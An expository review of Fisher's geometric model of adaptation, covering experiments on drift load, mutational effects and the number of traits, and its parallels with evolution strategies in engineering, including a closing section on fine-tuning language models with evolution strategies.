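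At population sizes of 3 and 10, all six populations from the fit ancestor declined in fitness. Of the four from unfit ancestors, one rose, two stayed almost constant and one fell slightly. The fit and unfit populations ended closer together in fitness than they began, mainly because the fit ones got worse. Five of the six populations at sizes 30 and 100 ended fitter than the fit ancestor. DNA sequences showed no more shared mutations than chance would produce, which rules out contamination between cultures as the cause of the convergence.

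Two changes could stop a decline in fitness. Harmful mutations might become more damaging in unfit viruses, so that selection removes them more easily, or more mutations might become helpful. To tell these apart, Silander and colleagues compared 50 parents with 50 randomly chosen offspring in each of three fit and three unfit populations, which differed about 300-fold in fitness. The average effect of a mutation did not differ significantly between the fit viruses (0.29) and the unfit ones (0.40). The estimated share of helpful mutations was zero in the fit viruses and 16 per cent in the unfit ones. The latter is close to the share of about 18 per cent that populations of size 3 needed in simulations to hold their fitness steady.

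Fisher's model predicts this rise in the share of helpful mutations. If each harmful mutation could be repaired only by its own reversal, the share would have grown in proportion to the log-fitness lost. It grew faster, so other mutations must also have been able to compensate for the damage, as they can in the model's space of traits.

It is less certain that the populations had reached equilibrium. To check the larger ones, Silander and colleagues kept three copies of the fittest population of size 100 at size 250 for another 275 generations. None changed significantly in fitness, but the formula predicts that this increase in size would eventually remove 60 per cent of the drift load. Either the remaining load was too small to measure, or the experiment was too short. Tenaillon, a co-author of the study, wrote in 2014 that the existence of such equilibria was still debated.

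The experiment also fit the formula's assumptions poorly. Of the mutations that fixed, 89 per cent changed the DNA letter C to T, so DNA changes and their reversals were far from equally frequent. Different mutations could still have opposite effects on a trait, but nobody measured whether those effects balanced. Mutations were also too common for the formula, which requires Nu to be well below 1. Tenaillon and colleagues estimated the mutation rate at about 0.1 per virus per generation and the effective population sizes, after allowing for growth between transfers, at 15 to 1,250. Nu was therefore between about 1.5 and 125.

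Tenaillon and colleagues also used an experiment by Isabel Novella and colleagues on vesicular stomatitis virus. Fitness again converged to levels that depended on population size, but the populations had evolved for only about 40 generations. These doubts also apply to the numbers of traits that Tenaillon and colleagues inferred from the two viruses.

### When the worst trait determines fitness

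In Fisher's model, a good trait can partly make up for a bad one. Many biological systems allow less compensation. For example, if one enzyme in a pathway is very slow, improving the others hardly increases the pathway's output. Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish (2026), in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, study the extreme case, in which the worst trait alone determines fitness.

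In one model, each trait has a score between 0 and 1, equal to the fitness the organism would have if all its other traits were perfect. Fitness is the lowest score, so an organism with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 has a fitness of 0.8. A mutation that improves only the first trait can raise fitness to 0.9 at most, because the second trait then becomes the limit. A mutation that lowers the third score from 1 to 0.85 has no effect on fitness, so selection cannot remove it. If each mutation affects k randomly chosen traits out of n, only a fraction k/n of mutations affect the trait that limits fitness.

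One might expect such an organism to have a much heavier load than Fisher's. To calculate it, Labourel and colleagues first ask how fitness would be distributed across all possible genotypes without selection. They assume that the share of genotypes with a score above f for a given trait is (1 − f)^b. The number b measures how strongly genotypes are skewed towards bad values. Half of all genotypes score above 0.5 if b = 1, but only one in 1,024 does if b = 10. For the organism's fitness to exceed f, all n traits must score above f, and the share of genotypes that achieve this is

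(1 − f)^(nb).

Ten traits with b = 1 are therefore equivalent to one trait with b = 10. Weighting this distribution by fitness to the power N − 1 gives an equilibrium load of

L = nb/(N + nb).

The exponent is N − 1 instead of 2N − 2 because Labourel and colleagues use the Moran model, in which individuals die and are replaced one at a time and drift is twice as strong for the same N. With 1,000 traits, b = 1 and N = 10,000, the load is 9.1 per cent. This is higher than the 2.5 per cent found earlier only because drift is stronger and fitness falls in a straight line instead of along a bell-shaped curve. Fisher's model also gives exactly 9.1 per cent under the same assumptions.

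The two models agree because volume grows with distance from the optimum in the same proportion in both. A trait's defect is the amount by which its score falls short of 1. In both models, halving every trait's defect halves the organism's overall defect, so the surfaces of equal fitness are scaled copies of one shape, a sphere in Fisher's model and a cube in the worst-trait model. With two traits, the combinations with an overall defect below 0.1 fill an area of 0.0079 in Fisher's model and 0.01 in the worst-trait model. Below 0.2, both areas are four times as large. With n traits, doubling the defect multiplies either volume by 2ⁿ, because the shape affects volume only by a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio.

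Labourel and colleagues prove that the same load follows from any rule with this scaling property. Examples include adding up the defects, intermediate rules in which the worst traits count for more, and rules that favor perfecting one trait at the expense of the rest. The rule can also combine traits one way within modules and another way between them.

Orr's rate of adaptation does not share this generality, so two organisms with the same equilibrium load can approach it at very different speeds.

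Labourel and colleagues leave open whether real organisms satisfy the scaling condition, which they say may fail for traits whose contributions to fitness multiply, such as survival and fertility. With b = 1, the multiplicative load is 1 − (N/(N + 1))ⁿ. For 1,000 traits, this is 9.5 per cent at N = 10,000, close to the 9.1 per cent above, and 63 per cent at N = 1,000, compared with 50 per cent under the scaling condition. The condition therefore makes little difference in this case when the load is small.

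The parameter b is a bigger problem for inferring complexity from equilibrium fitness, because only the product nb appears in the formula. A hundred traits with b = 10 produce the same load as 1,000 traits with b = 1. Labourel and colleagues cite data on random DNA sequences that appear consistent with values of b spanning several orders of magnitude. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* describes a similar effect as a "mutational entropy", which pulls a population towards the trait values that mutation alone would make most common. If b is typically large, even big populations could carry substantial loads. Labourel and colleagues suggest that this perspective may help explain why most enzymes are only moderately efficient, although many could work several orders of magnitude faster.

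### The paradox of robustness

The drift load does not depend on the strength of selection, α. Organisms can evolve protection against their own mutations, such as chaperones, which are proteins that help other proteins fold correctly even when a mutation has made them unstable. In the model, such protection lowers α, so the same errors in the traits reduce fitness less, but the drift load at which the population settles does not change.

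The population with 1,000 traits and N = 1,000 has a log-fitness deficit of 0.25. A mutation that halves α immediately cuts the deficit to 0.125. If the extra chaperones reduce log fitness by 0.02, the mutation still has an advantage of about 0.1 and can easily spread. But selection on the traits is now weaker, so drift carries them farther from their best values until their deficit is 0.25 again. With the 0.02 from the chaperones, the total deficit is 0.27, which is worse than before the mutation. A second halving of α would have the same immediate advantage and the same long-term loss.

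Steven Frank called this the paradox of robustness in 2007. Tenaillon reports from work with Pierre-Alexis Gros that populations fall into the trap only when they are small relative to the number of traits. With N = 100,000 in the example, the original deficit is only 0.0025, so protection that lowers fitness by 0.02 would do more harm than good. Some bacteria that live only inside host cells may have fallen into the trap. They have small effective populations, unstable proteins and very high levels of chaperones, as the model predicts, but this pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

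### Conflict over a single trait

A larger population reduces drift load, but it does not help if genes within the organism have different optima. For example, some genes are active only when inherited from the mother and others only when inherited from the father, and the two sets can favour different growth rates in the offspring. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (Rautiala and Gardner, 2023) gives Fisher's model two optima that differ in a single trait. Each mutation is assigned to one optimum and spreads if it brings the organism closer to it.

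The trait never settles, because each party keeps undoing the other's progress. It also moves outside the range between the two optima, because a mutation can jump from beyond one optimum to beyond the other and still be an improvement for the party that controls it. If all mutations are equally likely, the next successful one is at least as likely to leave the trait outside this range as inside it.

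The damage also extends to undisputed traits, because a mutation that moves the disputed trait far enough in one party's favour can spread despite harming other traits. Rautiala and Gardner averaged 500 simulation runs of 100 successful mutations each and found that the typical error per trait stayed roughly constant as they added traits. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total distance from the optimum therefore grew roughly as √n, where n is the number of traits. With the bell-shaped fitness curve, the loss in log-fitness would then grow in proportion to n, as drift load does, but it would not shrink as the population size N increases.

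With two or more traits and equal control, each party would on average be better off accepting the other's optimum than continuing the conflict. Natural selection doesn't lead either party to give up control, because doing so would make that party worse off at the next step.

Modules remove this cost of complexity entirely, though they leave the drift load unchanged. If each mutation affects only one trait, the undisputed traits move steadily to their best values and only the disputed one keeps fluctuating. The √n result also depends on mutations being equally likely to land anywhere in trait space. Smaller mutations would presumably do less damage to the undisputed traits, since none could carry the organism far from either optimum in one step.

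## Estimating the number of dimensions from data

Nobody can count the n dimensions of Fisher's model by looking at an organism, because each is an independent combination of features that selection acts on. But experimenters can infer n without identifying the traits, by measuring quantities that n affects, such as how much the harm from mutations varies and how much fitness small populations lose. The estimates range from about 0.2 to 40, and those for *E. coli* alone range from 0.2 to 26.

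### The spread of harmful effects

At the optimum every mutation is harmful. If n traits all have the same λ (the strength of selection on a trait times the variance of mutational effects on it), the harm to log-fitness is λ/2 times the sum of n squared standard normal variables. As in the derivation of effective dimensionality, its mean is nλ/2 and its variance nλ²/2. Dividing the square of the mean by the variance cancels λ and leaves n/2. Therefore

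n = 2 × (mean harm)² / (variance of harm).

The harm follows a gamma distribution with shape n/2 and scale λ. Because harm is recorded as a negative selection coefficient s, the selection coefficients follow a negative gamma distribution. If the traits are unequal, the formula gives the effective dimensionality instead of n.

With few traits, many mutations do almost no harm and a few do a lot. As the number of traits, n, grows, the large and small shifts in different traits average out, until all mutations are about equally harmful. The share of mutations that do less than a tenth of the average harm is a quarter if n = 1, 10 per cent if n = 2 and about one in 6,000 if n = 10.

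Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues made single-letter changes in the genome of vesicular stomatitis virus and measured the fitness of each mutant. The mutations reduced fitness by 0.139 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19, which gives n = 2 × (0.139/0.19)², or about 1.1. Martin and Lenormand applied the formula to this virus and four other species. They obtained 0.9 to 1.8 for yeast, 2.2 to 2.5 for fruit flies, 2.6 for the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and 0.21 for *E. coli*, although Tenaillon quotes their figure for bacteria as 0.5.

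An estimate of 0.21 cannot be a number of traits, and even effective dimensionality is never below 1, however unequal the traits are. Something else must be making the effects of mutations in *E. coli* more variable. One possibility is that most mutations affect no trait that matters in the laboratory. If an organism has ten equal traits, and 90% of mutations affect none of them while the other 10% affect all of them, the formula gives 0.18.

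Measurement error also lowers the estimate, because it adds to the variance. With ten traits and an average harm of 0.03, errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 reduce the estimate from 10 to 1.7 unless the experimenters subtract the error variance. A third bias arises if the organism is away from its optimum, where the effects of mutations have the same average but a larger variance. The formula then gives n/(1 + 2ε), where ε is the log-fitness deficit divided by the average harm. With 11 traits and a deficit five times the average harm, the estimate is one. Martin and Lenormand tried to avoid this bias by using experiments that found few or no helpful mutations.

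They also checked whether the distributions had the gamma shape, which determines how skewed the effects should be for a given variance. Across eight data sets, the skew rose steeply with the variance, as predicted. But the *E. coli* data largely determine this fit, because their variance and skew are much larger than the others'. In six of the other seven data sets, the effects are less skewed than a gamma distribution implies.

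The estimated number of dimensions may also depend on which mutations the experimenters make. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (2025) notes recent evidence that different classes of mutation can have different distributions of effects. The *E. coli* estimate came from transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into the genome and usually disable the gene they land in, while the virus estimate came from single-letter changes.

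### Helpful mutations and recovery from damage

We can estimate n from helpful mutations because each one tends to remove a smaller fraction of the fitness deficit when there are more traits. Under the conditions given earlier for large mutations, the average helpful mutation removes 2/(n + 2) of the deficit. If the deficit is 0.1 and helpful mutations have an average advantage of 0.01, then n is 18. If the same average comes from mutations that have fixed, the fraction is 4/(n + 4) and n is 36. An experimenter therefore has to know how much selection has already filtered the sample.

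Small advantages are also hard to detect. If experimenters missed every advantage below 0.01 in the first case, the average of the rest would be about 0.019 and the estimate would fall from 18 to 8.5.

Thomas Bataillon and colleagues (2011) studied beneficial mutations in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in several environments and estimated about 3 dimensions. Ana Sousa and colleagues (2012) started from *E. coli* carrying antibiotic resistance mutations that reduced fitness, and estimated 26. Lília Perfeito and colleagues (2014) let *E. coli* accumulate harmful mutations, followed its recovery, and estimated 9. Tenaillon reviews all three studies but does not try to reconcile their estimates.

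The number of dimensions, n, can also be estimated from pairs of mutations. Epistasis is the difference between the log-fitness effect of two mutations together and the sum of their separate effects. With the bell-shaped fitness curve, it averages zero and has variance nλ², twice the variance of single effects at the optimum. Tenaillon reports that two data sets quantitatively support this prediction. Since the average harm is nλ/2, n equals four times the squared average harm divided by the variance of epistasis. But measuring epistasis combines the errors of several fitness measurements, which again pushes the estimate down. Tenaillon also notes that the published version of the method assumes the starting genotype is at the optimum.

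### Fitness at different population sizes

A third method is to estimate n from the drift load, which is about n/(4N) in log-fitness. Experimenters can compare populations of two sizes, so they don't need to know the maximum fitness. If populations of 100 and 1,000 settle at log-fitnesses that differ by 0.09, then n is 4 × 0.09/(0.01 − 0.001), or 40.

In 2007, Tenaillon and colleagues used this approach on the two virus experiments described in the previous section and estimated about 10 dimensions for one virus and 40 for the other. Unlike the first method, this one doesn't assume universal pleiotropy, but it requires populations that have reached equilibrium, which was doubtful in both experiments.

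The estimated number of traits, n, also depends on the shape of the fitness peak. The difference of 0.09 would imply 20 traits if the peak were sharp (Q = 1) and 80 if it had a flat top (Q = 4). The estimate is also proportional to the effective population size, N, so overestimating N by a factor of two doubles n.

### Mutants in many environments

In 2020, Grant Kinsler, Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and Dmitri Petrov measured the fitness of hundreds of adaptive yeast mutants in 45 environments, many of which differed only slightly from the one in which the mutants had evolved. They then asked how many underlying traits would be needed to reproduce those measurements.

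If only one trait matters, a mutant's advantage is its effect on that trait multiplied by the trait's importance in the environment. A mutant A that is twice as advantageous as mutant B in one environment must then be twice as advantageous in all of them, so a single environment in which B does better than A rules out the one-trait explanation. With more traits, the advantage is a sum of such products, one for each trait. The smallest number of products that fits a table of mutants' advantages across environments, apart from noise, estimates the number of traits. In Fisher's model with n traits and optima that differ between environments, the table needs up to n + 1 products, because the harm from a mutation's total size adds a product that is the same in every environment.

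Kinsler and colleagues detected eight traits. A few of them accounted for nearly all the variation in fitness in environments similar to the original one, but some that hardly mattered there had large effects in less similar environments. The mutations therefore affected more traits than selection had acted on when they arose. Eight is best read as a minimum, since the method misses any trait that none of the mutations changed, or whose effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

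### Why the estimates disagree

| Method | Organism | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of harmful effects | *E. coli* | 0.2 | Organism at its optimum, every mutation affects all traits |
| | Vesicular stomatitis virus | 1.1 | |
| | Yeast | 0.9–1.8 | |
| | Fruit fly | 2.2–2.5 | |
| | *C. elegans* | 2.6 | |
| Helpful mutations | *P. fluorescens* | 3 | Sample represents the available helpful mutations |
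| | *E. coli* | 26 | |
| Damage and recovery | *E. coli* | 9 | Same model describes harmful and helpful mutations |
| Fitness at different population sizes | Two viruses | 10 and 40 | Populations at equilibrium, mutations rare |
| Many environments | Yeast | 8 | Effects on traits add up |

The estimates disagree partly because of bias and noise. They also disagree because, as João Lourenço and colleagues expected, the spread of harmful effects reflects how many traits a typical mutation affects, while the drift load reflects how many traits selection acts on.

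An organism might have 40 equal traits in 20 modules of two, with each mutation changing both traits in one module. The first method gives 2 and the third gives 40, and both are correct because they measure different things. The method based on helpful mutations gives 2 if the whole fitness deficit lies in one module. If all 20 modules are equally far from their optima, it gives 78, because a mutation can remove at most a twentieth of the deficit. Estimates from helpful mutations can therefore differ widely even for one organism, depending on what the experimenters did to make it unfit.

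Tenaillon also suggests interpreting the first method's estimates as measures of pleiotropy. If every mutation affected many equal traits, nearly all mutations would be similarly harmful. No experiment has found this, so either n is small or universal pleiotropy is wrong. The virus estimates of 10 and 40 favour the second explanation, to the extent that they are reliable.

Martin and Lenormand kept the assumption of universal pleiotropy and attributed the low values to correlations between traits. Typical correlations of about 0.45 in both mutation and selection would keep effective dimensionality at or below 2.5. This would explain the values for the fruit fly and the nematode but, as they acknowledged, not for *E. coli*. They mentioned modules as a possible reason, since m equal modules would reduce the estimate from n to n/m.

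For modelling short-term adaptation or the effects of random mutations, Tenaillon recommends using few traits if every mutation affects all of them. For long-term adaptation, he recommends using more traits, with each mutation affecting only some of them. Putting the first method's estimate into Orr's formula would make the cost of complexity look almost negligible.

### How fitness effects change as populations adapt

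For any number of dimensions n, Fisher's model with a Gaussian fitness function predicts that as a population approaches its optimum, the average effect of a mutation stays the same, the effects become less variable, and a smaller proportion of mutations are beneficial.

Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, tested how these effects changed in Lenski's *E. coli* populations. They inserted transposons throughout the genomes of the ancestors and of bacteria from all 12 populations after 50,000 generations. Each collection of mutants contained more than 100,000 different insertions, which together disrupted over 78 per cent of the genes. They grew the mutants together and sequenced their DNA to track which became more common. They excluded two of the evolved strains because the measurements were unreliable.

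Most insertions changed fitness by no more than 2 or 3 per cent. The average effect showed no consistent trend over 50,000 generations, but some individual mutations became more harmful in one strain or less harmful in another. For 13 per cent of mutations, the effect in at least one strain differed from the effect in the ancestor. The model predicts both results, because epistasis averages zero but varies from one pair of mutations to the next.

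A second experiment looked more closely at the early generations of one population.

| Generation | Fitness gain | Helpful insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | about 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| 15,000 | about 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

The fall in helpful mutations fits Fisher's model, but it would also fit most other models. A second population gave very similar results. The harmful mutations fit less well. In the basic model, the worst mutations should become less harmful as the population adapts, because a step directly away from the optimum reduces fitness less when the optimum is near. Couce and colleagues found no discernible change in the harmful tail.

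The fate of individual helpful mutations is also hard to reconcile with the model. Of the mutations that helped the ancestor, only 5.9 per cent still helped after 2,000 generations, while 77 per cent had become neutral and 17 per cent harmful. If the population had moved straight towards its optimum, and the 70 per cent fitness gain typical of 50,000 generations was the ancestor's whole fitness deficit, then in Fisher's model with many traits more than a third of these mutations should still have helped at generation 2,000. Sideways steps would lower that share, but to reach 5.9 per cent they would have to turn the direction of the optimum by almost a right angle.

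Couce and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Helpful insertions often occurred in groups of genes that work together, and once one mutation has shut down an unneeded process, disabling another gene in that process has no further effect. In Fisher's model, the second mutation would move the trait as far as the first. Tenaillon had warned in 2014 that mutations that disable a gene may not behave as the model predicts, because they push a trait to its minimum. The mismatch may therefore apply more to insertions than to subtler mutations.

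Couce and colleagues also found that the advantages of beneficial mutations followed an exponential distribution at 2,000 and 15,000 generations but not in the ancestor. They were testing extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample and predicts an exponential tail for well-adapted populations. Martin points out that any model whose distribution meets the theory's conditions makes the same prediction, so the result is not specific to Fisher's model. However, the result fits poorly with very low values of n, because with two equal traits and large mutations, Fisher's model predicts that all advantages up to the size of the deficit are equally common.

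Yeast gave a different result for the average effect. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* examined 144 strains from 12 populations, six in each of two environments, and found that insertions became more harmful on average in one environment but not in the other. According to *Epistasis and evolution*, this increase in harm occurred over 10,000 generations in a set of 91 mostly harmful insertions, and it was not uniform across them. Some insertions had the same effect in every strain, while the effects of others depended on particular genes or on the strain's overall fitness. A peak sharper than the bell-shaped curve would make the average mutation more harmful near the optimum, but this explanation would require a differently shaped peak in each environment for the same yeast.

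Fitting the whole model to data is a harder test than checking one trend. In 2016, François Blanquart and Thomas Bataillon compared the model with several experimentally measured fitness landscapes. According to Hwang and colleagues, the comparison cast doubt on how broadly trait-based models apply.

### Comparing species by complexity

None of these estimates supports ranking whole species by complexity. Martin and Lenormand made the most direct attempt, using the number of genes as a rough guide to the number of traits. Their estimates of n rose with gene number (correlation 0.84). They predicted from these estimates that a nematode would adapt about ten times more slowly than *E. coli*, given the same supply of mutations and fitness deficit.

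The correlation is based on only nine estimates from five species, and four of the estimates are from yeast. The experiments also used different kinds of mutations and different measures of fitness. For example, the virus's fitness was measured by growth in competition, and the flies' by survival. The virus has five genes but a higher estimate than *E. coli*, which has nearly 5,000. Even the average harm of a mutation in this virus is uncertain, since two kinds of experiment gave values that differed by a factor of about 60.

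Switching methods can change which organism appears to have more dimensions. Based on the spread of harmful mutational effects, vesicular stomatitis virus has fewer dimensions than the nematode, which has an estimated 2.6. But the virus's estimate from equilibrium fitness is at least 10, well above the nematode's. Nobody has applied the equilibrium method to a nematode, which would require keeping small populations for a very long time.

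Gene number is also a doubtful check on the estimates. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* notes that the multicellular alga *Volvox carteri* has as many genes as its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. In that study's artificial networks, the estimate from drift load and the number of independent outputs were both more closely related to the task than to the size of the network. If the same is true of organisms, a species has no single value of n, and a bacterium may have fewer traits under selection in a flask of glucose than in a gut.

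## Evolution strategies, a form of random search in engineering

An evolution strategy is an optimisation method that changes a design's variables at random and keeps or averages the better results. The standard theory of its speed uses the same geometry as Fisher's model. The main difference is that an engineer can keep every improvement, whereas a population loses most of its helpful mutations to drift. The engineer also knows how many variables the design has, but nobody knows exactly how many traits selection acts on in a bacterium.

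### Wind tunnels and nozzles

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were students at the Technical University of Berlin in the early 1960s. They wanted to find shapes with low drag or high thrust by altering real objects and measuring the result. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, date the decisive experiment to June 1964, when the students adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. Changing one variable at a time worked less well than random changes, and so did a method that estimated which way was uphill. The students' procedure had only two rules:

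- change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, and
- keep the new version unless it is worse than the old one.

Schwefel later applied the procedure to a nozzle for a mixture of hot water and steam. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* explains that he built the nozzles from conical segments, so a list of diameters at 10-millimetre intervals described each shape. Mutations could change the diameters in steps of 2 millimetres and also duplicate or delete segments, so the number of variables evolved too. The final nozzle looked strange but performed very well, and engineers took a while to understand the flow inside it.

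In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that a search with fixed steps could get stuck where all the neighbouring settings were worse and any improvement needed a larger jump than the mutations allowed. This led to the use of continuous variables and normally distributed changes, which made the method much easier to analyse.

### The rate of progress

The simplest evolution strategy keeps one current design and tries one new candidate at a time, made by adding an independent, normally distributed change with standard deviation σ to each of the n variables. When n is large, the length of the change is nearly always close to σ√n, so it is a mutation of size r = σ√n in Fisher's model. The usual test problem is the sphere model, in which quality depends only on the distance z from the best design.

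A random step brings the design closer to the optimum by about (r/√n)(y − x), where y is a standard normal variable and x is the scaled mutation size. The strategy rejects every step with y below x, so the average gain per trial is (r/√n)G(x), with G(x) as before. This is the progress rate, the expected reduction in distance per generation. Dividing it by z and replacing r with 2zx/√n gives the relative gain,

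(2x/n) × (φ(x) − x[1 − Φ(x)]).

With n variables, average progress per trial peaks at a scaled step size of x ≈ 0.61, where 27 per cent of trials succeed and each trial removes on average 0.20/n of the remaining distance to the optimum. Halving the distance takes about 3.4n trials, or 340 with 100 variables. Mutations of the same scaled size are the most likely to fix in a population, because xG(x) determines both average progress and the probability of fixation.

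Rechenberg derived the 1/n relationship approximately in his 1971 dissertation. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) describes a later proof that the convergence rate is of order 1/n when there are many variables.

In Orr's model, the rate of adaptation at the best mutation size falls as 1/n², with the extra factor of n coming from drift. With 1,000 traits and z = 1, a typical helpful mutation of the best size has s = 0.001, so only about one in 500 survives, whereas an evolution strategy keeps them all. The strategy needs about 3,400 trials to halve its distance to the optimum, while Orr's population needs about 2.5 million mutations. Later halvings take the population longer than the first, but not the strategy.

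### The one-fifth rule

These figures hold only if the steps shrink in proportion to the remaining distance. If the step size stays fixed at its initial best value, x doubles every time the distance halves, and after three halvings fewer than one trial in a million succeeds. Steps that are much too small also slow progress. Rechenberg called the useful range of step sizes the evolution window. On the sphere, progress stays above half its maximum over about a ninefold range.

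An engineer doesn't know the distance to the optimum and so can't calculate x, but can count successes. If more than 27 per cent of trials succeed, the steps are too small, and if fewer succeed, they are too large. Rechenberg also analysed a straight corridor in which quality rises steadily along the length but any step through a wall fails. The best success rate there is 18.4 per cent. He chose 20 per cent as a compromise, and this became the one-fifth rule. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) notes that Luc Devroye, and Michael Schumer and Kenneth Steiglitz, arrived at the same idea independently.

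Aiming for a success rate of 20 instead of 27 per cent reduces the speed on the sphere by only about 7 per cent. Schwefel recommended counting successes over about n trials and then changing σ by up to 15 per cent. *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules* (2019) describes a version that adjusts σ after every trial. For example, each success could multiply σ by 1.5 and each failure divide it by the fourth root of 1.5, so that one success and four failures cancel out.

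The rule makes mutations smaller as the optimum gets closer, a pattern that Orr assumed in his 1998 calculation without a biological reason. It can fail where even tiny steps succeed less than a fifth of the time, as may happen at a sharp ridge. The rule then keeps shrinking the steps, and the search stalls before it reaches the optimum.

### Averaging the better candidates

Suppose that a strategy tries m candidates from the same starting point and moves to the average of the best k. Selection favours candidates that move towards the optimum, so their average still does. Their sideways movements are nearly at right angles to one another, so averaging shortens the sideways part by a factor of √k and reduces the harm it does by a factor of k. Beyer's name for this effect is genetic repair. The relative gain per generation on the sphere becomes

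(2x/n) × (c − x/k),

where c is the average y of the selected candidates. For a single step, the corresponding expression is (2x/n)(y − x).

The best scaled size, x, is now kc/2, which can be far larger than 0.61. With the best 27 of 100 candidates, c is about 1.2 and the best x is about 16. Almost every candidate at that size is worse than the starting point, yet the average of the best 27 is better. With 10,000 variables, each generation removes about 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance, a hundred times as much as one trial of the simple strategy removes.

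However, each generation also uses a hundred trials. Beyer and Schwefel report that averaging can increase progress per generation by a factor of up to m, but on the noise-free sphere it never needs fewer trials than the simple strategy for the same progress. Its benefit is that m computers or wind tunnels can work at once. The best proportion of trials to keep is about 27 per cent, the same as the best success rate of the simple strategy.

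### Learning the shape of the landscape

The variables in a real design are rarely equally important. Suppose half of them have ξ times the curvature of the other half, so that an error of the same size raises the loss ξ times as much. The search soon corrects the sensitive variables and then improves the others slowly, like an organism whose remaining error lies on a weak axis. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2021) cite a proof by Jens Jägersküpper that halving the remaining loss on such a problem takes a number of trials proportional to nξ, where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables and ξ = 1,000, halving the loss takes tens of thousands of trials, compared with a few hundred when all the variables are equally important.

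A strategy can remove the factor ξ by learning which directions matter. The best-known method, covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), changes the distribution of its mutations as it runs. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) explains that CMA-ES shrinks mutations along directions of high curvature and enlarges them in directions that have produced improvements. Once the distribution matches the landscape, the ellipsoid becomes a sphere in suitably stretched coordinates, so ξ disappears but the factor n remains.

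Learning all the variances and correlations for n variables requires estimating n(n + 1)/2 numbers. That is 5,050 for 100 variables and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion, so very large problems need a simpler description of the landscape.

### Noisy scores

An engineer's measurements also contain errors, so the strategy sometimes selects a worse candidate. Near the optimum, the real differences between candidates become smaller than the noise, and progress stops. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* points out that the number of measurements needed to resolve a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an improvement a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many measurements.

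Beyer and Arnold, in *The Steady State Behavior of (µ/µI, λ)-ES on Ellipsoidal Fitness Models*, calculated where an averaging strategy settles. If e is the standard deviation of the noise, the average remaining deficit is about

ne/(4kc).

This has the same form as the drift load, n/(4N), with kc/e in place of the population size N. If the strategy keeps 27 of 100 candidates and e is 0.01, kc/e is about 3,300. If the deficit at distance z is z²/2, a search over 100 variables settles at a deficit of 0.0076 and a distance of 0.12. With 1,000 variables, the deficit is ten times as large, but the distance rises only to 0.39 because it grows as √n.

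The curvatures of the ellipsoid don't appear in the formula, just as the strength of selection doesn't affect drift load. Beyer and Arnold explain this by assuming that every axis contributes equally to the deficit once the search has settled, much as the energy of a gas is divided equally among its kinds of motion. They had no rigorous proof, but simulations on three ellipsoids with 30 and 100 variables agreed closely with the formula. In one, the most sensitive variable had 10,000 times the curvature of the least sensitive. The formula requires a suitable step size. One common method of adjusting it shrank the steps too early, leaving the search farther from the optimum.

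Noise also gives averaging an advantage per trial. The simple strategy becomes less efficient as noise increases, but according to Beyer and Schwefel, an averaging strategy with enough candidates can approach the simple strategy's noise-free efficiency at any finite noise level if there are enough variables.

### A limit on methods that only compare

A counting argument shows that no strategy can avoid the factor n if its only information from each trial is whether the new candidate is better than the current one.

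Suppose the optimum may lie anywhere within a distance z of the starting point. After T yes-or-no answers, a method can reach at most 2ᵀ different designs for any given sequence of random numbers. To guarantee a design within z/2 of the optimum, balls of radius z/2 around these designs must cover the ball of radius z. Each smaller ball has 1/2ⁿ of the larger ball's volume, so the method needs at least 2ⁿ designs, and T must be at least n. The simple strategy takes 3.4n trials, which is therefore within a factor of 3.4 of the best possible.

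Ranking many candidates together gives more information than the same number of yes-or-no answers. There are about 2⁵²⁵ possible rankings of 100 candidates, which allows up to 5.25 bits per trial and lowers the limit to about 0.19n trials, still proportional to n. A method that calculates the slope of the landscape in every direction isn't subject to this limit, because each calculation gives n numbers.

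### Language models with billions of parameters

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, numerical values that training adjusts. Engineers normally calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then change all of them in the direction that reduces it. Random search looks impractical by comparison, because on a sphere with seven billion equally important variables, the simple strategy would need about 24 billion trials to halve its distance to the optimum.

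Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless improved models of this size with only 30 candidates per generation. Each candidate was a copy of the model with random noise added to every parameter. The strategy scored the candidates and moved the model by a weighted average of their changes, with positive weights for above-average scores and negative weights for the rest. One test was the Countdown task, which asks for a given total using a few numbers and basic arithmetic, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

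Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those of two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which adjust a model to make highly scored answers more likely. All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
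|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 8 | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

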